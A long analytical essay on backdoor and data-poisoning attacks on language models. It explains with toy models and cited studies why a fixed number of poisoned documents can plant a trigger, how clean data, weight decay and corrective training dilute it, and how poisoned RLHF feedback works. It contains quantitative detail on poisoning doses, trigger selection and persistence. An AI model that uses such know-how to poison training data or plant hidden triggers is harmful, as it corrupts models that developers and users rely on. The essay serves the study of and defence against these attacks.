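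The two-parameter model satisfies premise 3 by design because it has a parameter that only the trigger can affect. Real networks have no parameter this separate. Souly and colleagues used five poisoned batches to plant the German backdoor in an almost fully trained Pythia model, then continued its ordinary training on clean text. The attack's success declined slowly, roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean updates, whereas the backdoor in the two-parameter model would have stayed at full strength. This supports the claim that a short period of clean training leaves the backdoor roughly, but not exactly, where it was.

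### Weight decay brings the share back

The one-pass calculation describes a run that stops after a limited number of updates. Training until the loss could fall no further would give a different answer, which depends on weight decay. This common technique shrinks every parameter slightly toward zero at each update to keep the model from relying heavily on patterns that few examples support, such as a trigger that appears in 250 documents.

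In plain gradient descent, weight decay is equivalent to adding a penalty of (λ/2)·w² to the average loss, where λ sets its strength. In the two-parameter model, the part of the loss that depends on the trigger's weight becomes

(k/N) · ln(1 + e^−(b + w)) + (λ/2) · w²

The loss is lowest where its slope is zero, which gives

λ · w = (k/N) · (1 − p)

The left side is the pull of weight decay toward zero, and the right side is the average push from the poisoned documents. The number of poisoned documents, k, and the size of the corpus, N, appear only as the ratio k/N, so they affect the backdoor's strength at this optimum only through that ratio.

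For even odds, w must be 7 and p 0.5, so the share of poisoned documents must be 14λ. If λ is 0.00001, that share is 0.014%, and 250 poisoned documents are enough in a corpus of about 1.8 million. In a corpus 20 times as large, the same 250 documents give an optimal w of 0.7, and the trigger produces the behavior only about 0.2% of the time. An attacker would need 5,000 poisoned documents for even odds.

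Weight decay changes the result because its penalty does not shrink as the corpus grows. Makhlouf and colleagues' objective is a sum of losses with no penalty. Adding clean documents increases the clean part of that sum but does not change which trigger weight minimizes the poisoned part. Dividing the sum by N to get an average leaves the best weight unchanged too. With weight decay, dividing the losses by N shrinks the gradient from the poisoned documents, while the penalty still pulls the weight toward zero as strongly as before.

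Without weight decay, the loss on a poisoned document keeps falling as w rises, so w would grow forever under unlimited training. A single poisoned document would eventually plant the backdoor if the model trained on it enough times. The number of poisoned documents therefore matters on its own only because real training stops. If training never stopped, any number would be enough without weight decay, and the share of poisoned documents would decide the outcome with weight decay.

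Between the two extremes, dilution appears gradually. Suppose the poisoned documents are spread evenly over T updates and each update shrinks w by a fraction d, which is the learning rate times λ. If each poisoned document adds the same amount, the fraction of the total that survives to the end of training is

(1 − e^(−dT)) / (dT)

If d is one millionth, a run of 100,000 updates keeps 95% of the total, a run of a million keeps 63%, and a run of 10 million keeps only 10%. Doubling the clean data has almost no effect on the backdoor's weight in the shortest run but nearly halves it in the longest. Pythia's full training run had 143,000 updates, which would be short enough for the attacker at this invented rate but not at a rate ten times higher. The argument therefore holds only if the run is short enough that weight decay removes little of what the poisoned documents added. Training on 20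 times as much data with the same batch size takes 20 times as many updates, so this condition can hold for a small model and fail for a large one trained on more data.

### When clean text contains the trigger

The argument also depends on the trigger being rare. Hacker News user sfink described the 2025 study as a test of "non-contended poisoning" and asked what would happen if the poison had to compete with something that appears in ordinary training data. Another user, a-dub, expected the attacker to need many more documents if the trigger were as common as the word "a".

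The two-parameter model gives a simple answer. Suppose m clean documents contain the trigger without the behavior. They have x = 1 and y = 0, so they now act directly on w. The k poisoned documents push the probability up with a total force of k · (1 − p), and the m clean documents push it down with a total force of m · p. The forces balance when

k · (1 − p) = m · p

p = k / (k + m)

With enough training, the model learns how often the behavior actually occurs in documents that contain the trigger. Suppose one clean document with the trigger occurs in every 100 million tokens. Ignoring weight decay, the table shows what happens to 250 poisoned documents in the four corpora of the 2025 study.

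| Training tokens | Clean documents with the trigger | Probability of the behavior when the trigger is present |
|---|---|---|
| 12 billion | 120 | 68% |
| 40 billion | 400 | 38% |
| 140 billion | 1,400 | 15% |
| 260 billion | 2,600 | 9% |

To keep the probability at 68% in the largest corpus, the attacker would need about 5,400 poisoned documents, the same share as 250 in the smallest. The percentages are limits that the model approaches as it trains. At the step size used above, one pass with 250 poisoned documents brings the model close to them for every corpus in the table.

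The backdoor depends on the poisoned share of documents that contain the trigger, and the rest of the corpus doesn't affect that share. A Hacker News user called charcircuit gave the example of a training set with one document about the best vacuum cleaner. A few poisoned documents can change what the model says about vacuum cleaners, even if the set also contains millions of documents of source code. If the trigger occurs in a fixed proportion of clean text, a fixed number of poisoned documents makes up a smaller share as the corpus grows, so the attacker needs a constant poisoning rate. If the trigger never occurs in clean text, the share is 100% even with a single poisoned document, and the attack then depends on whether the model has had enough exposures to learn the behavior.

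Premise 1 can therefore be slightly false without much harm to the conclusion, but the rate at which the trigger can appear in clean documents falls as the corpus grows. For the probability to stay at least 90% with 250 poisoned documents, no more than about 28 clean documents can contain the trigger. That is one document per 9 billion tokens or so in a corpus of 260 billion tokens, and one per 540 billion or so in the 15 trillion tokens of Llama 3.1 405B's training set. A string that seems absent from a small sample of the web could easily occur more often than that.

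Rarity also limits what an attacker can do with the backdoor. The user dweinus noted that the attacker has to get the rare string in front of the finished model. Another user, jjk166, argued that a string people already use will appear in clean training data, while ordinary users are unlikely to set off a backdoor tied to a string nobody uses. These points weaken the case that such backdoors are dangerous, but they don't affect the explanation of why a fixed number of poisoned documents can plant them.

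The k/(k + m) formula probably overstates the opposition in a real network. The two-parameter model's only input is whether the trigger is present, so a clean document with the trigger always counts against the poisoned ones. A language model also uses the surrounding text. If the trigger appears in clean documents only as part of a product code, the model could learn to treat it normally there and to produce gibberish after it elsewhere. In a short run, though, the formula might understate the opposition. sfink suggested that the result would depend on whether the poisoned or the real data is more consistent with the rest of the training set. Ordinary prose after the trigger is consistent with almost everything a model has learned, so a few such documents might weaken the backdoor more than the formula predicts.

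### What would support or refute the argument

Experiments can check the predictions from these derivations, but a change in batch size, learning rate or model size could hide dilution or be mistaken for it.

| Change to the training data or setup | Result if the argument is right | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| More clean text without the trigger, with the same model, batch size and learning rate | The required number of poisoned documents stays the same | The required number rises steadily with the amount of clean text |
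| More clean documents that contain the trigger | Success falls, and the attacker needs a constant share | Success stays the same however many of these documents there are |
| A planted behavior with no trigger | Success depends on the poisoning rate | A fixed number of poisoned documents works at any corpus size |
| Clean examples of the same task as the poison, without the trigger | They have no more effect than unrelated text | They weaken or strengthen the backdoor much more than unrelated text does |
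| Further training on clean text after the last poisoned document | The backdoor stays at about the same strength | The backdoor soon disappears |

The prediction in the first row is the best tested, and the runs that held the model fixed are the fairest test of it. The formulas that Souly and colleagues fitted to their fine-tuning runs imply that the required number of poisoned examples grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset size. The one-pass calculation implies no growth at all, so one of its premises may be slightly wrong, or the formulas may be limited.

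The test in the second row best distinguishes the argument from competing explanations. An experimenter could keep the model, the corpus size and the poisoned documents fixed, and replace some ordinary clean documents with clean documents that contain the trigger, a hundred in one run and a thousand in another. The poisoning rate, the number of training steps and the model's ability to learn from few examples would stay the same, so an explanation based only on those factors gives no reason to expect a weaker backdoor. If the argument is right, the backdoor should weaken sharply, and the required number of poisoned documents should rise with the number of clean documents that contain the trigger.

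## Whether clean text is silent when it lacks the trigger

The argument is that clean updates leave the triggered behavior roughly unchanged because no clean document contains the trigger. This follows in the two-parameter model, where the trigger has its own weight, w, but a language model has no such weight. Its tokenizer usually splits a trigger into pieces that also occur in ordinary text, and the layers that process the trigger also process everything else. A clean document can therefore change how the model responds to a trigger the document does not contain.

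Even in the two-parameter model, clean text can weaken the backdoor through the other parameter, b. The log-odds of the behavior after the trigger are b + w, so the triggered behavior weakens slightly whenever clean documents bring b back down to −7. More generally, clean text counteracts whatever part of the backdoor is stored in shared parameters.

For a network of any size, suppose z is the log-odds of the planted behavior on a prompt with the trigger. After a small update on one clean document, z changes by approximately

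change in z ≈ −η · (g · h)

The vector g is the gradient of the clean document's loss, and h lists how strongly z responds to each parameter. The dot product g · h multiplies the two numbers for each parameter and adds up the results. It is zero if no parameter affects both the loss and z, or if the products cancel. Vectors are orthogonal when their dot product is zero, so Premise 3 means that clean gradients are, on average, orthogonal to the backdoor.

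### A poison in a direction that clean data never uses

Mathematicians can prove the premise for simple models. Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, studied a linear classifier, which multiplies each input feature by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. A positive score means one class and a negative score the other. Training finds the weights f that minimize

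½‖f‖² + C · Σ max(0, 1 − y · (f · x))

where y is 1 or −1 depending on the correct class. The first term penalizes large weights. The second adds up the losses on all the examples, and an example costs nothing once its score is on the correct side by at least 1. C sets how much the examples count against the penalty.

The attacker adds one example, r · u, to the training data and labels it class 1. The vector u is a direction of length 1, and r is the poison's strength. To set off the backdoor later, the attacker adds a multiple of u to an input. The theorem requires every clean example to have a value of exactly zero along u. Peinemann and colleagues suggest that such a direction could come from pixels that are always blank or a category that never changes. Under this condition, they proved that the best classifier trained with the poison gives the same outputs on all clean inputs as the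 best classifier trained without it.

The proof splits the weights into a part g perpendicular to u and an amount a along u. The squared length of f is then ‖g‖² + a². Clean scores depend only on g, and the poison's score depends only on a, so the whole objective separates into two:

½‖g‖² + C · (sum of clean losses)

½a² + C · max(0, 1 − a·r)

Training can minimize the expressions for a and g separately. The clean examples do not appear in the expression for a, so they cannot weaken the backdoor. The poison cannot change clean behavior because it does not appear in the expression for g. If r is greater than 1/√C, the minimum is at a = 1/r, which gives the poisoned example a score of 1. If clean scores lie between −B and B, adding B copies of the poison vector to any input raises its score enough to put it in the attacker's class, regardless of the number of clean examples, n.

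This is an exact form of premise 3, but it holds under narrow conditions. The proof of identical clean behavior covers only linear models, and the result assumes an objective that sums the losses. With an average loss and a fixed weight decay λ, C becomes 1/(λn), so the required strength rises to √(λn), which is the weight-decay exception again.

The more important condition is that clean data never use the poison's direction. Peinemann and colleagues also treated an attacker who picks a direction at random, which clean examples will usually overlap a little. Suppose that the cosine between the poison and any clean example is at most τ, and that no clean example is longer than R. In the worst case, all n clean examples push against the poison. Their proof is for a single poisoned example, but the same balance of forces gives the number k of identical copies that is always enough:

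k ≥ 1/(C·r²) + n·τ·R/r

Setting k to 1 and solving for r gives the published bound. The first term is a fixed number of poisoned examples, and the second is a fixed share of the clean data. The table uses invented values, with C at 0.01 and both r and R at 1.

| Largest overlap τ | 10,000 clean examples | 1 million | 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.0001 | 101 | 200 | 10,100 |
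| 0.001 | 110 | 1,100 | 100,100 |

A tiny overlap has almost no effect in a small dataset but dominates in a large one. An experiment could therefore find that the number of poisoned examples needed is constant over a wide range of dataset sizes without showing that it stays constant beyond that range. But the table overstates the danger to the attacker, because real clean examples don't all push the model in the same direction, and those it already classifies well don't push it at all. In tests on image, text and tabular datasets, Peinemann and colleagues reached 100% attack success with much weaker poison than the bound requires.

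### Why another theory gives a share

*When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues, May 2026) seems to contradict this theory. It gives its results in terms of the poisoned fraction of the training set. The researchers modeled two classes of data as clouds of points with random variation in every direction. The attacker takes a fraction of the examples from one class, shifts them by a distance α along a trigger direction, and changes their labels. The researchers calculated how strongly the trained model responds to that direction when the numbers of examples and features are both large.

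The difference between the theories comes from the variation of clean data along the trigger direction, which Flynn and colleagues allow and the special case above excludes. Let v be the variance of clean data in that direction. For squared loss and a small poisoned fraction k/n, their formula for a trigger unrelated to the difference between the classes simplifies to

relative strength ≈ k·α² / (k·α² + n·(v + λ′))

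where λ′ is the weight decay, rescaled by a factor that depends on the data. Relative strength compares the model's response with the level it would reach if neither clean variation nor weight decay held it back. If v and λ′ are both zero, the relative strength is 100% for any k and n, as in the special case. If either is above zero, n multiplies it, and the attacker needs a constant share.

With no weight decay, α = 1, v = 0.001 and 250 poisoned examples, the relative strength is 96% with 10,000 training examples, 20% with a million and 0.25% with 100 million. The formula has the same form as k/(k + m), the limit for a trigger that occurs in m clean documents. Clean variation along the trigger direction weakens the backdoor in the same way as clean documents that contain the trigger, even though each clean example contains only a trace of it.

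Flynn and colleagues also proved that, for a given trigger strength, the most damaging direction is the one in which clean data vary least. When they tested this on a ResNet-18, a standard image network, with 5% of its training data poisoned, the attack worked best along low-variance directions. Because they kept that share fixed, the experiment doesn't test whether an attacker needs a certain number of poisoned examples or a certain share of the training data.

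Text doesn't fit either theory neatly. If the model had an input feature for "contains this exact string", that feature would not vary in clean data. But the model receives tokens, and the trigger's individual tokens do vary in clean text. The model has to compute from them whether the whole string is present, and we would need to measure whether clean text disturbs that computation.

### Measured angles between backdoor and clean gradients

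Perfectly orthogonal clean and backdoor gradients would be 90 degrees apart. In *Exploring the Orthogonality and Linearity of Backdoor Attacks*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2024) tested a range of attacks on a ResNet-18 trained to classify small images. For each attack, they measured the angle between the average gradient over a batch of clean images and the average over a batch of triggered ones. By the end of training, the angle was 61 to 79 degrees for most attacks, and 79 for an attack that uses a small patch as its trigger. Raising the poisoned share of the data from 1% to 50% barely changed the angle.

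An attack whose trigger combined ordinary image features had an angle of only 43 degrees. This fits the theory, because a trigger made of features found in clean images shares more of the network's parameters with those images.

The researchers also proved that if clean training moves the parameters only in directions orthogonal to the backdoor's gradient, the model's output on triggered inputs stays the same. The proof treats the network as approximately linear in its parameters, so the change in output is the dot product of the gradient and the movement, which is zero. In a corresponding experiment, they trained the network on poisoned data for 10 passes and then on clean data alone for 100, and the patch backdoor still succeeded every time.

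These measurements support premise 3 only loosely. Zhang and colleagues follow a convention that counts about 70 degrees as orthogonal, but the cosine of 70 degrees is 0.34, and two random directions in a network with millions of parameters would have a cosine very close to zero. The patch trigger's angle of 79 degrees has a cosine of 0.19. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025), an ordinary backdoor in a language model had nearly the same cosine with the clean task, 0.20, and its success fell from 100% to 70% after fine-tuning on clean data.

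One measurement of the angle therefore doesn't predict how long a backdoor will last. If the cosine between loss gradients is positive, a small training step on clean data would lower the loss on triggered inputs, which should help the backdoor. The language model's backdoor faded anyway, so the cause must be something the average gradient at one point doesn't capture, such as how the gradients change during training.

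### Triggers that use ordinary language machinery

Researchers have also searched language models for the internal components responsible for a backdoor. Much of this work uses Gaperon, a family of open French and English models whose developers planted harmless triggers during pretraining. Each trigger is a sequence of three Latin words that makes the model switch from English to French or German.

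In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied attention heads, which move information from one position in the text to another. They ran the model on a prompt with a fake trigger, replaced one head's output with its average output under the real trigger, and measured how much more likely the French or German continuation became. They then did the same without triggers, comparing English prompts with prompts in the target language. This identified the ten heads that mattered most for the trigger and the ten that mattered most for ordinary language choice. The two groups shared about three to six heads, depending on the model and language. Random groups of ten would rarely share even one.

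Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, followed the French trigger, three words that the tokenizer splits into nine tokens, through the 8-billion-parameter model. In layers 3 to 7 of 32, many attention heads combine those tokens into a signal at the last position of the prompt, and no single head contributes more than about 3% of the effect. When the researchers shuffled the nine tokens, the heads had almost no effect. Reordering whole words mattered much less, since four of the five new orders still worked at least 96% of the time.

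In most of the later layers, a classifier trained to tell French from English text still labeled the triggered prompts as English. The final layer then turned the trigger's signal into French words, using the same component that produces French when the text is French. Kulumba and colleagues interpret the signal in those earlier layers as orthogonal to the model's ordinary representation of language, but they note that the model has no stable direction for French there, so the orthogonality is uncertain. Their blocking experiments are stronger evidence that the signal exists, because blocking it also prevented the switch to French.

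In this model, one part of the trigger mechanism is specific to the backdoor and recognizes an unusual combination of words, while the part that writes French is also used for ordinary text. Clean French text keeps training the shared part, which probably helps the backdoor survive. But clean text also trains the early heads that assemble word pieces into words. If it changes their output, the final layer may no longer respond to the trigger signal. Neither study measured how clean updates affect these components, and both examined only language switching, so a gibberish backdoor might work differently.

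A removal experiment provides more direct evidence that backdoors share parameters. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) took six models containing eight backdoors, each with its own trigger, and removed one backdoor at a time by training for 20 steps on text in which that trigger had an ordinary continuation. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the backdoor for German, or one that controlled capital letters, also suppressed the backdoor for French, although the French trigger never appeared in the removal data. Backdoors that produced a fixed sentence mostly survived the removal of the other kinds.

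An update can therefore weaken a backdoor without containing its trigger. But these updates contained a different trigger and taught the model to ignore it. A control run on clean text alone left the backdoors intact, but it lasted only 20 steps, or about 84 million tokens. That is less than a tenth of the average number of tokens between poisoned documents in the training data of the largest model in the 2025 pretraining study.

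### Fast repair near the trigger, slow fading at the trigger

In the Pythia experiments by Souly and colleagues, a model trained on batches made up entirely of poisoned sequences still answered ordinary prompts in English, but it sometimes switched to German after a near-trigger. With further clean training, the model soon responded normally to nearly all near-triggers again, while the backdoor itself faded much more slowly.

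Ordinary web text is unlikely to contain those particular near-triggers, yet training on clean text corrected the model's response to them. The model probably first learned too broad a rule, such as switching to German after any odd-looking foreign words. Clean text contains plenty of odd words followed by English, so training on it weakens the broad rule but not the narrow one tied to the exact trigger. Clarke and colleagues found a related effect in fine-tuning, where clean examples can determine which feature the model treats as the trigger.

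A third parameter in the small model shows why the two responses would change at such different speeds. Suppose the log-odds of the behavior are −7 for ordinary text, an unfamiliar string adds 6, and the exact trigger adds another 10. Training on clean text that contains unfamiliar strings then removes the 6.

| Prompt | Before clean training | After clean training |
|---|---|---|
| Near-trigger | 27% | 0.1% |
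| Exact trigger | 99.99% | 95% |

The exact trigger loses as much log-odds as the near-trigger, but its success rate started near 100%, where even a large loss in log-odds can leave the rate almost unchanged.

This may also explain another of the Pythia results. Souly and colleagues planted backdoors with three different mixtures of poisoned and clean batches, then trained on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps. All three backdoors worked almost perfectly at first and faded at different rates. One initially faded faster than another but was stronger after 3,000 steps. With only three cases, the researchers did not claim to know what makes a backdoor last.

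The logarithmic fading appeared in the checkpoint from near the end of Pythia's training, which had about 1,000 updates left after the poison. On a logarithmic curve, each tenfold increase in clean updates lowers the backdoor's success rate by the same amount, so going from 100 updates to 1,000 lowers it as much as going from 10 to 100.

Fading of that kind would make the required number of poisoned documents nearly constant. As an invented example, suppose that a poisoned document's effect shrinks by 10 percentage points each time the number of updates since the model trained on it grows tenfold, and that on average 70% of the effect remains at the end of a run. A run 22 times as long would leave about 57%, so the attacker would need about 24% more documents, or 310 instead of 250. An increase of that size would be easily consistent with the results from full pretraining.

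### When clean examples erased the backdoor

Clean data had a stronger effect in the fine-tuning experiments on Llama. Souly and colleagues put all the poisoned examples and their matching refusals at the start of training, followed by harmless instructions. After 100,000 harmless examples, the attack's success rate was close to zero, regardless of how many poisoned examples the model had trained on.

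None of those later examples contained the trigger or a refusal. They showed the model answering requests, which if anything resembles the planted behavior of complying. When the researchers mixed the poison evenly into a dataset of the same size, the backdoor worked. One of the 50 poisoned examples would then come up about every 2,000 examples, so the model never went long without training on one. The amount of clean data since the last poisoned example matters more here than the total amount.

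Clean training also made the backdoor harder to plant afterward. Twenty poisoned examples at the end of fine-tuning were not enough, and the attack needed more poisoned examples after 10,000 harmless ones than after 1,000. Souly and colleagues suggest that the harmless examples shifted the model's weights in a way that made the behavior harder to learn, but they have no firm explanation. The Pythia checkpoints showed no such effect, but that test used thousands of poisoned sequences, which could have hidden an effect this small.

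These results refute the strong form of premise 3, in which clean documents without the trigger leave the backdoor unchanged. They are compatible with a weaker form, in which clean documents do not consistently train the model to behave normally after the trigger but can damage the backdoor as a side effect. At least three kinds of side effect are possible.

- Weight decay shrinks the backdoor's parameters whatever the clean text contains. It probably explains little of the fading in Pythia. At the rate of one millionth per update used in the earlier illustration, 1,000 updates would remove only 0.1% of the trigger's weight. Weight decay would also do about ten times as much damage in ten times as many updates over such a short run, which doesn't match a logarithmic curve.
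- Drift is the sum of many small changes with no consistent direction. If each clean update moved the log-odds up or down by 0.01 at random, the typical net change would be about 0.3 after 1,000 updates and 3 after 100,000. A consistent push of the same size in one direction would reach 10 after only 1,000.
- Overwriting happens when clean text needs parameters that the backdoor also uses. Training then moves them to suit the clean text and can break the link between recognizing the trigger and producing the behavior. This could happen quickly at first, while the most fragile parts of the backdoor fail, and slow down later, which fits the Pythia curve better than weight decay does.

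If clean documents consistently trained the model against the backdoor, the attacker would have to add poison in proportion to the corpus. The side effects of clean text can be much weaker than that, especially if poisoned documents recur throughout training and restore what the clean text has damaged. But this doesn't guarantee that a fixed number of poisoned documents will always be enough. If 250 were spread evenly over the 15 trillion tokens of Llama 3.1 405B's training set, they would be 60 billion tokens apart, compared with about a billion in the largest pretraining run by Souly and colleagues.

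## Poisoning in which clean data does oppose the behavior

Clean text that lacks the trigger seems to weaken a backdoor only as a side effect. By this argument, clean data should dilute the poison when it consistently trains against the planted behavior, and the poison's share of the data should then matter. This can happen when the behavior has no trigger, when clean documents contain the trigger, or when developers directly train the model out of the behavior. Researchers have studied all three situations, but mostly for other reasons, so some of the evidence is indirect.

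### Behaviors without a trigger

If a planted behavior has no trigger, every clean document that shows normal behavior counts against it. In the k/(k + m) formula, m then includes all the clean data, so the result is the poisoning rate.

In *Phantom Transfer*, a model instructed to favor a subject such as Catholicism wrote short answers to everyday prompts, and the researchers removed answers that referred to the subject. A model trained on these poisoned answers named the subject more often when asked for its favorite in some category. The clean examples were answers written without those instructions. They train the model toward neutral habits in the same situations, so they should oppose the poison.

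Opposition from the clean data would explain why doubling both the poison, from 2,000 to 4,000 examples, and the clean data left the attack no stronger. But the attack may already have reached full strength with 2,000. The researchers conclude from a wider series of mixtures that the percentage of poison determines success. However, their datasets came in only two sizes, so the required amount of poison could still follow a rule somewhere between a fixed share and a fixed number. If it grew with the square root of the dataset's size, for example, 2,000 examples among 5,000 would be equivalent to about 2,800 among 10,000. The 4,000 they used would exceed that by only about 40%, a difference that ordinary variation between runs could hide.

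They also compared two kinds of filler for a dataset that contained poisoned answers to open-ended prompts. The attack was significantly weaker with clean filler than with poisoned answers to narrow prompts, such as arithmetic questions. Either the clean examples weakened the attack, or the poisoned narrow answers strengthened it. A run with unrelated text as filler would help to distinguish these explanations.

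A better test would add a trigger to the same poison and check whether the effect then depends on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data. *Phantom Transfer* includes a triggered version, in which the model favors Catholicism mainly when the prompt mentions Ronald Reagan. It worked to some degree in all four models, but each trained on 25,000 poisoned and 25,000 clean examples. Because the mixture never varied, we can't tell whether the number or the share mattered.

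Dataset size may itself also affect this kind of attack. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, found that phantom transfer and related effects are strengthened both by adding more data and by regularization, which limits how far fine-tuning can change a model. The equal results in the phantom transfer comparison are therefore harder to interpret, because the larger dataset may have had an advantage besides its extra poison.

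Phantom transfer grew out of subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait, such as a liking for owls, from another model's output even when that output is only lists of numbers. In *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues traced the effect to "divergence tokens", the 5% to 18% of tokens where teachers with different biases would write different things. They found that mixing data from several teachers mostly suppresses the effect. This is expected if clean data opposes the trait, because an unbiased teacher's data would contradict the biased teacher's at the tokens that carry it. However, if mixing replaces biased examples instead of adding to them, it lowers their number as well as their share, which could also explain the suppression.

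Clarke and colleagues, who found that contrasting clean data can strengthen a backdoor, also used number lists. The strengthening disappeared when they removed the trigger from the poisoned examples. This is consistent with the idea that the trigger protects the behavior from clean data, although the poisoned lists had no effect on their own either.

### Triggered and untriggered aims at the same dose

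*Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* allows a rough comparison of behaviors with and without a trigger, each planted by poisoning 0.1% of the pretraining data. The three behaviors with triggers were producing gibberish, repeating a private prompt, and complying with harmful requests. The one without a trigger was an intended bias in the model's answers to 100 particular comparisons, half about products and half about facts, such as which of two rivers is longer.

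The biased comparisons survived later chat training, for both products and facts, although they should have been the hardest behavior to plant if untriggered behaviors always needed a larger share of poisoned data. The gibberish and the prompt repetition also survived, but the harmful compliance did not.

The untriggered attack had a narrow target. Clean text opposes a false belief about two printer brands only where it discusses those brands. The poison was 100 million tokens, or about a million per comparison if the researchers spread it evenly. A corpus of 100 billion tokens probably contains much less ordinary text comparing any one pair, so most of the relevant text may have been poisoned. If so, the topic itself works partly as a trigger, as in the vacuum cleaner example from Hacker News.

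The measure of success was also more lenient. The researchers counted a comparison as biased if the model gave the favored answer a higher probability than the alternative. If a model prefers the alternative 60 to 40, the favored answer has log-odds of −0.4, so a small increase is enough to change the result. In the two-parameter example, the behavior almost never appeared at first and started at log-odds of −7, so it would need a much larger increase.

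The experiment can't show whether the biased comparisons would need poison to make up a constant share of the training data, because only the gibberish backdoor was tested at lower doses and every model was trained on the same amount of text.

### Clean text that contains the trigger

In image classifiers, correctly labeled examples that carry the trigger penalize the backdoor and can lower its success rate, as *Circumventing Backdoor Defenses That Are Based on Latent Separability* (2022) notes.

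Clean examples that contain something similar to the trigger, but not the trigger itself, can also have a large effect. Bowers, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Poisoning Fine-tuning Datasets of Constitutional Classifiers*, found that adding these near-miss counterexamples raised the number of poisoned examples needed from about 32 to 256, an eightfold increase. In the Llama runs, the fitted formula gives a rise of only about a fifth for a hundred times more unrelated data.

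One pretraining result suggests otherwise. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* compares a rare trigger string, absent from ordinary text, with an ordinary string that can occur naturally. If clean documents that contain the trigger weaken a backdoor, the ordinary string should have been the less effective trigger. The table gives how often the finished agents showed the planted behavior at least once in 32 attempts, when poison made up 0.1% of a 100-billion-token corpus.

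| Parameters | Ordinary string | Rare string |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

The ordinary string was the stronger trigger at every size. This does not fit the simple prediction, but the dose may have been too high for the clean data's opposition to show. There were about 500,000 poisoned documents, at roughly 200 tokens each. If clean documents averaged 1,000 tokens, the corpus held about 100 million of them, and the string would have had to appear in one in 200 to match the number of poisoned documents, which few strings do.

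The effect of opposing clean data should become visible at lower doses. With 2,500 poisoned documents, one opposing document in every 40,000 clean ones would be enough to equal their number. The researchers tested doses that low in the largest model, but with the rare string and in single runs. The success rate was 20.0% at the full dose, 0.8% at a tenth of it, and 1.4% with 2,500 documents, which was 0.0005% of the corpus.

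Besides differing in frequency in clean text, the two triggers were tested on different kinds of prompts, and a model may more easily learn to associate a behavior with a string it already processes well. The comparison therefore shows that an ordinary string can make a strong trigger, but not how much clean text containing that string would weaken it.

### Training against the behavior without knowing the trigger

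Developers who do not know the trigger can still train against the behavior. Souly and colleagues tested this on their backdoors that made a model switch to German, treating German answers as a stand-in for harmful ones. Their corrective examples were German questions with English answers, all without the trigger.

The researchers started with two GPT-3.5 models that had learned the backdoor, one from 90 poisoned examples among 10,000 and the other from 180. Between 50 and 100 corrective examples weakened the backdoor sharply, and 100 or more brought its success rate below 30%, though not to zero. In the poisoned Pythia model, 2,000 corrective examples reduced the success rate almost to zero, whether or not the researchers had first trained the model on 52,000 ordinary instructions.

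In the earlier GPT-3.5 experiments, up to 100,000 English questions with English answers did not visibly weaken the backdoor. The gradient in the two-parameter model shows why 100 German questions could do more. An example that lacks the behavior pushes against it in proportion to p, the probability that the model would have shown the behavior on that example. The model almost never answers an English question in German, so p is very small there, one in 1,100 in the earlier illustration. When the question is in German, p is close to 1, so a corrective example initially pushes about 1,000 times as hard.

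That push must also affect the model's response to the trigger, which could happen if the trigger and a German question both act on the same component for writing German. The studies of the Gaperon models found that language-switching triggers share parts of the network with ordinary language choice.

Premise 2 therefore needs correcting, because a clean document without the trigger can penalize the triggered behavior if it contains something else that produces the same behavior. This also helps explain why the backdoor survived in the Llama experiments, where the researchers matched every poisoned example with a refusal. They had kept only harmful requests that Llama already refused, so training on the refusals had little to correct.

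Corrective examples weakened the backdoor more than the k/(k + m) formula predicts. With 100 corrective examples, the formula gives 47% for 90 poisoned examples and 64% for 180, but both models ended below 30%. The order probably matters, because the formula describes a mixture, whereas here all the corrective examples came after the poisoned ones, so the model had no chance to relearn the backdoor.

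The failed compliance backdoor in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* may be another example. After pretraining, the researchers trained their models to give safe answers to harmful requests, and this overwrote the backdoor. That training did not oppose gibberish output, and a backdoor that made the models produce gibberish survived with a hundredth as much poisoned data.

Another possible reason for the failure is that a pretrained model already tends to answer harmful requests before safety training, as Souly and colleagues point out. A poisoned document that shows such an answer therefore teaches the model little about the trigger. If the model would comply anyway with probability 0.9, a poisoned document adds only about a tenth of what it would add for a behavior the model almost never shows, because of the factor 1 − p in the two-parameter model. The backdoor may have been weak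 before safety training began. It had not vanished entirely, because the trigger still often made the poisoned models produce degenerate text.

### Poisoned preference data

*Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) describes a backdoor that required poisoning about 5% of the data, even though it had a trigger. The attack targeted reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people choose the better of two answers, a reward model learns to score answers as those people would, and the chat model then trains to produce answers that score well. The simulated attacker was an annotator who preferred the harmful answer whenever the prompt contained the trigger.

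The reward model was much easier to poison than the chat model. Without poison, a 7-billion-parameter reward model scored the safer answer higher in about 73% of test pairs. With 212 poisoned examples, or 0.5% of the data, that fell to about 42% when the trigger was present. The backdoor appeared in the chat model only when 5% of the data, about 2,100 examples, was poisoned.

Part of the gap may come from how RLHF turns scores into behavior. The training includes a penalty, with strength β, for moving away from the chat model's starting behavior. For a model choosing between one harmful and one safe answer, the best trade-off between reward and penalty is

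log-odds of the harmful answer = starting log-odds + Δr/β

where Δr is how much higher the reward model scores the harmful answer. Suppose that the starting log-odds are −4, a chance of about 2%, and that β is 0.25. If Δr is 0.2, the reward model ranks the pair wrongly, but the chance of a harmful answer rises only to 4%. Even odds need a Δr of 1. A few hundred poisoned examples could therefore reverse the reward model's rankings without having much effect on the chat model. Rando and Tramèr did find that the reward model preferred harmful answers by wider margins as they added poison.

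The attacker also has less control in the last stage, where the chat model writes its own answers and has to produce a harmful one before the reward model can reinforce it. More poisoned prompts give the chat model more chances to do so. Rando and Tramèr suggest another reason: RLHF tolerates mislabeled examples because human annotators often disagree.
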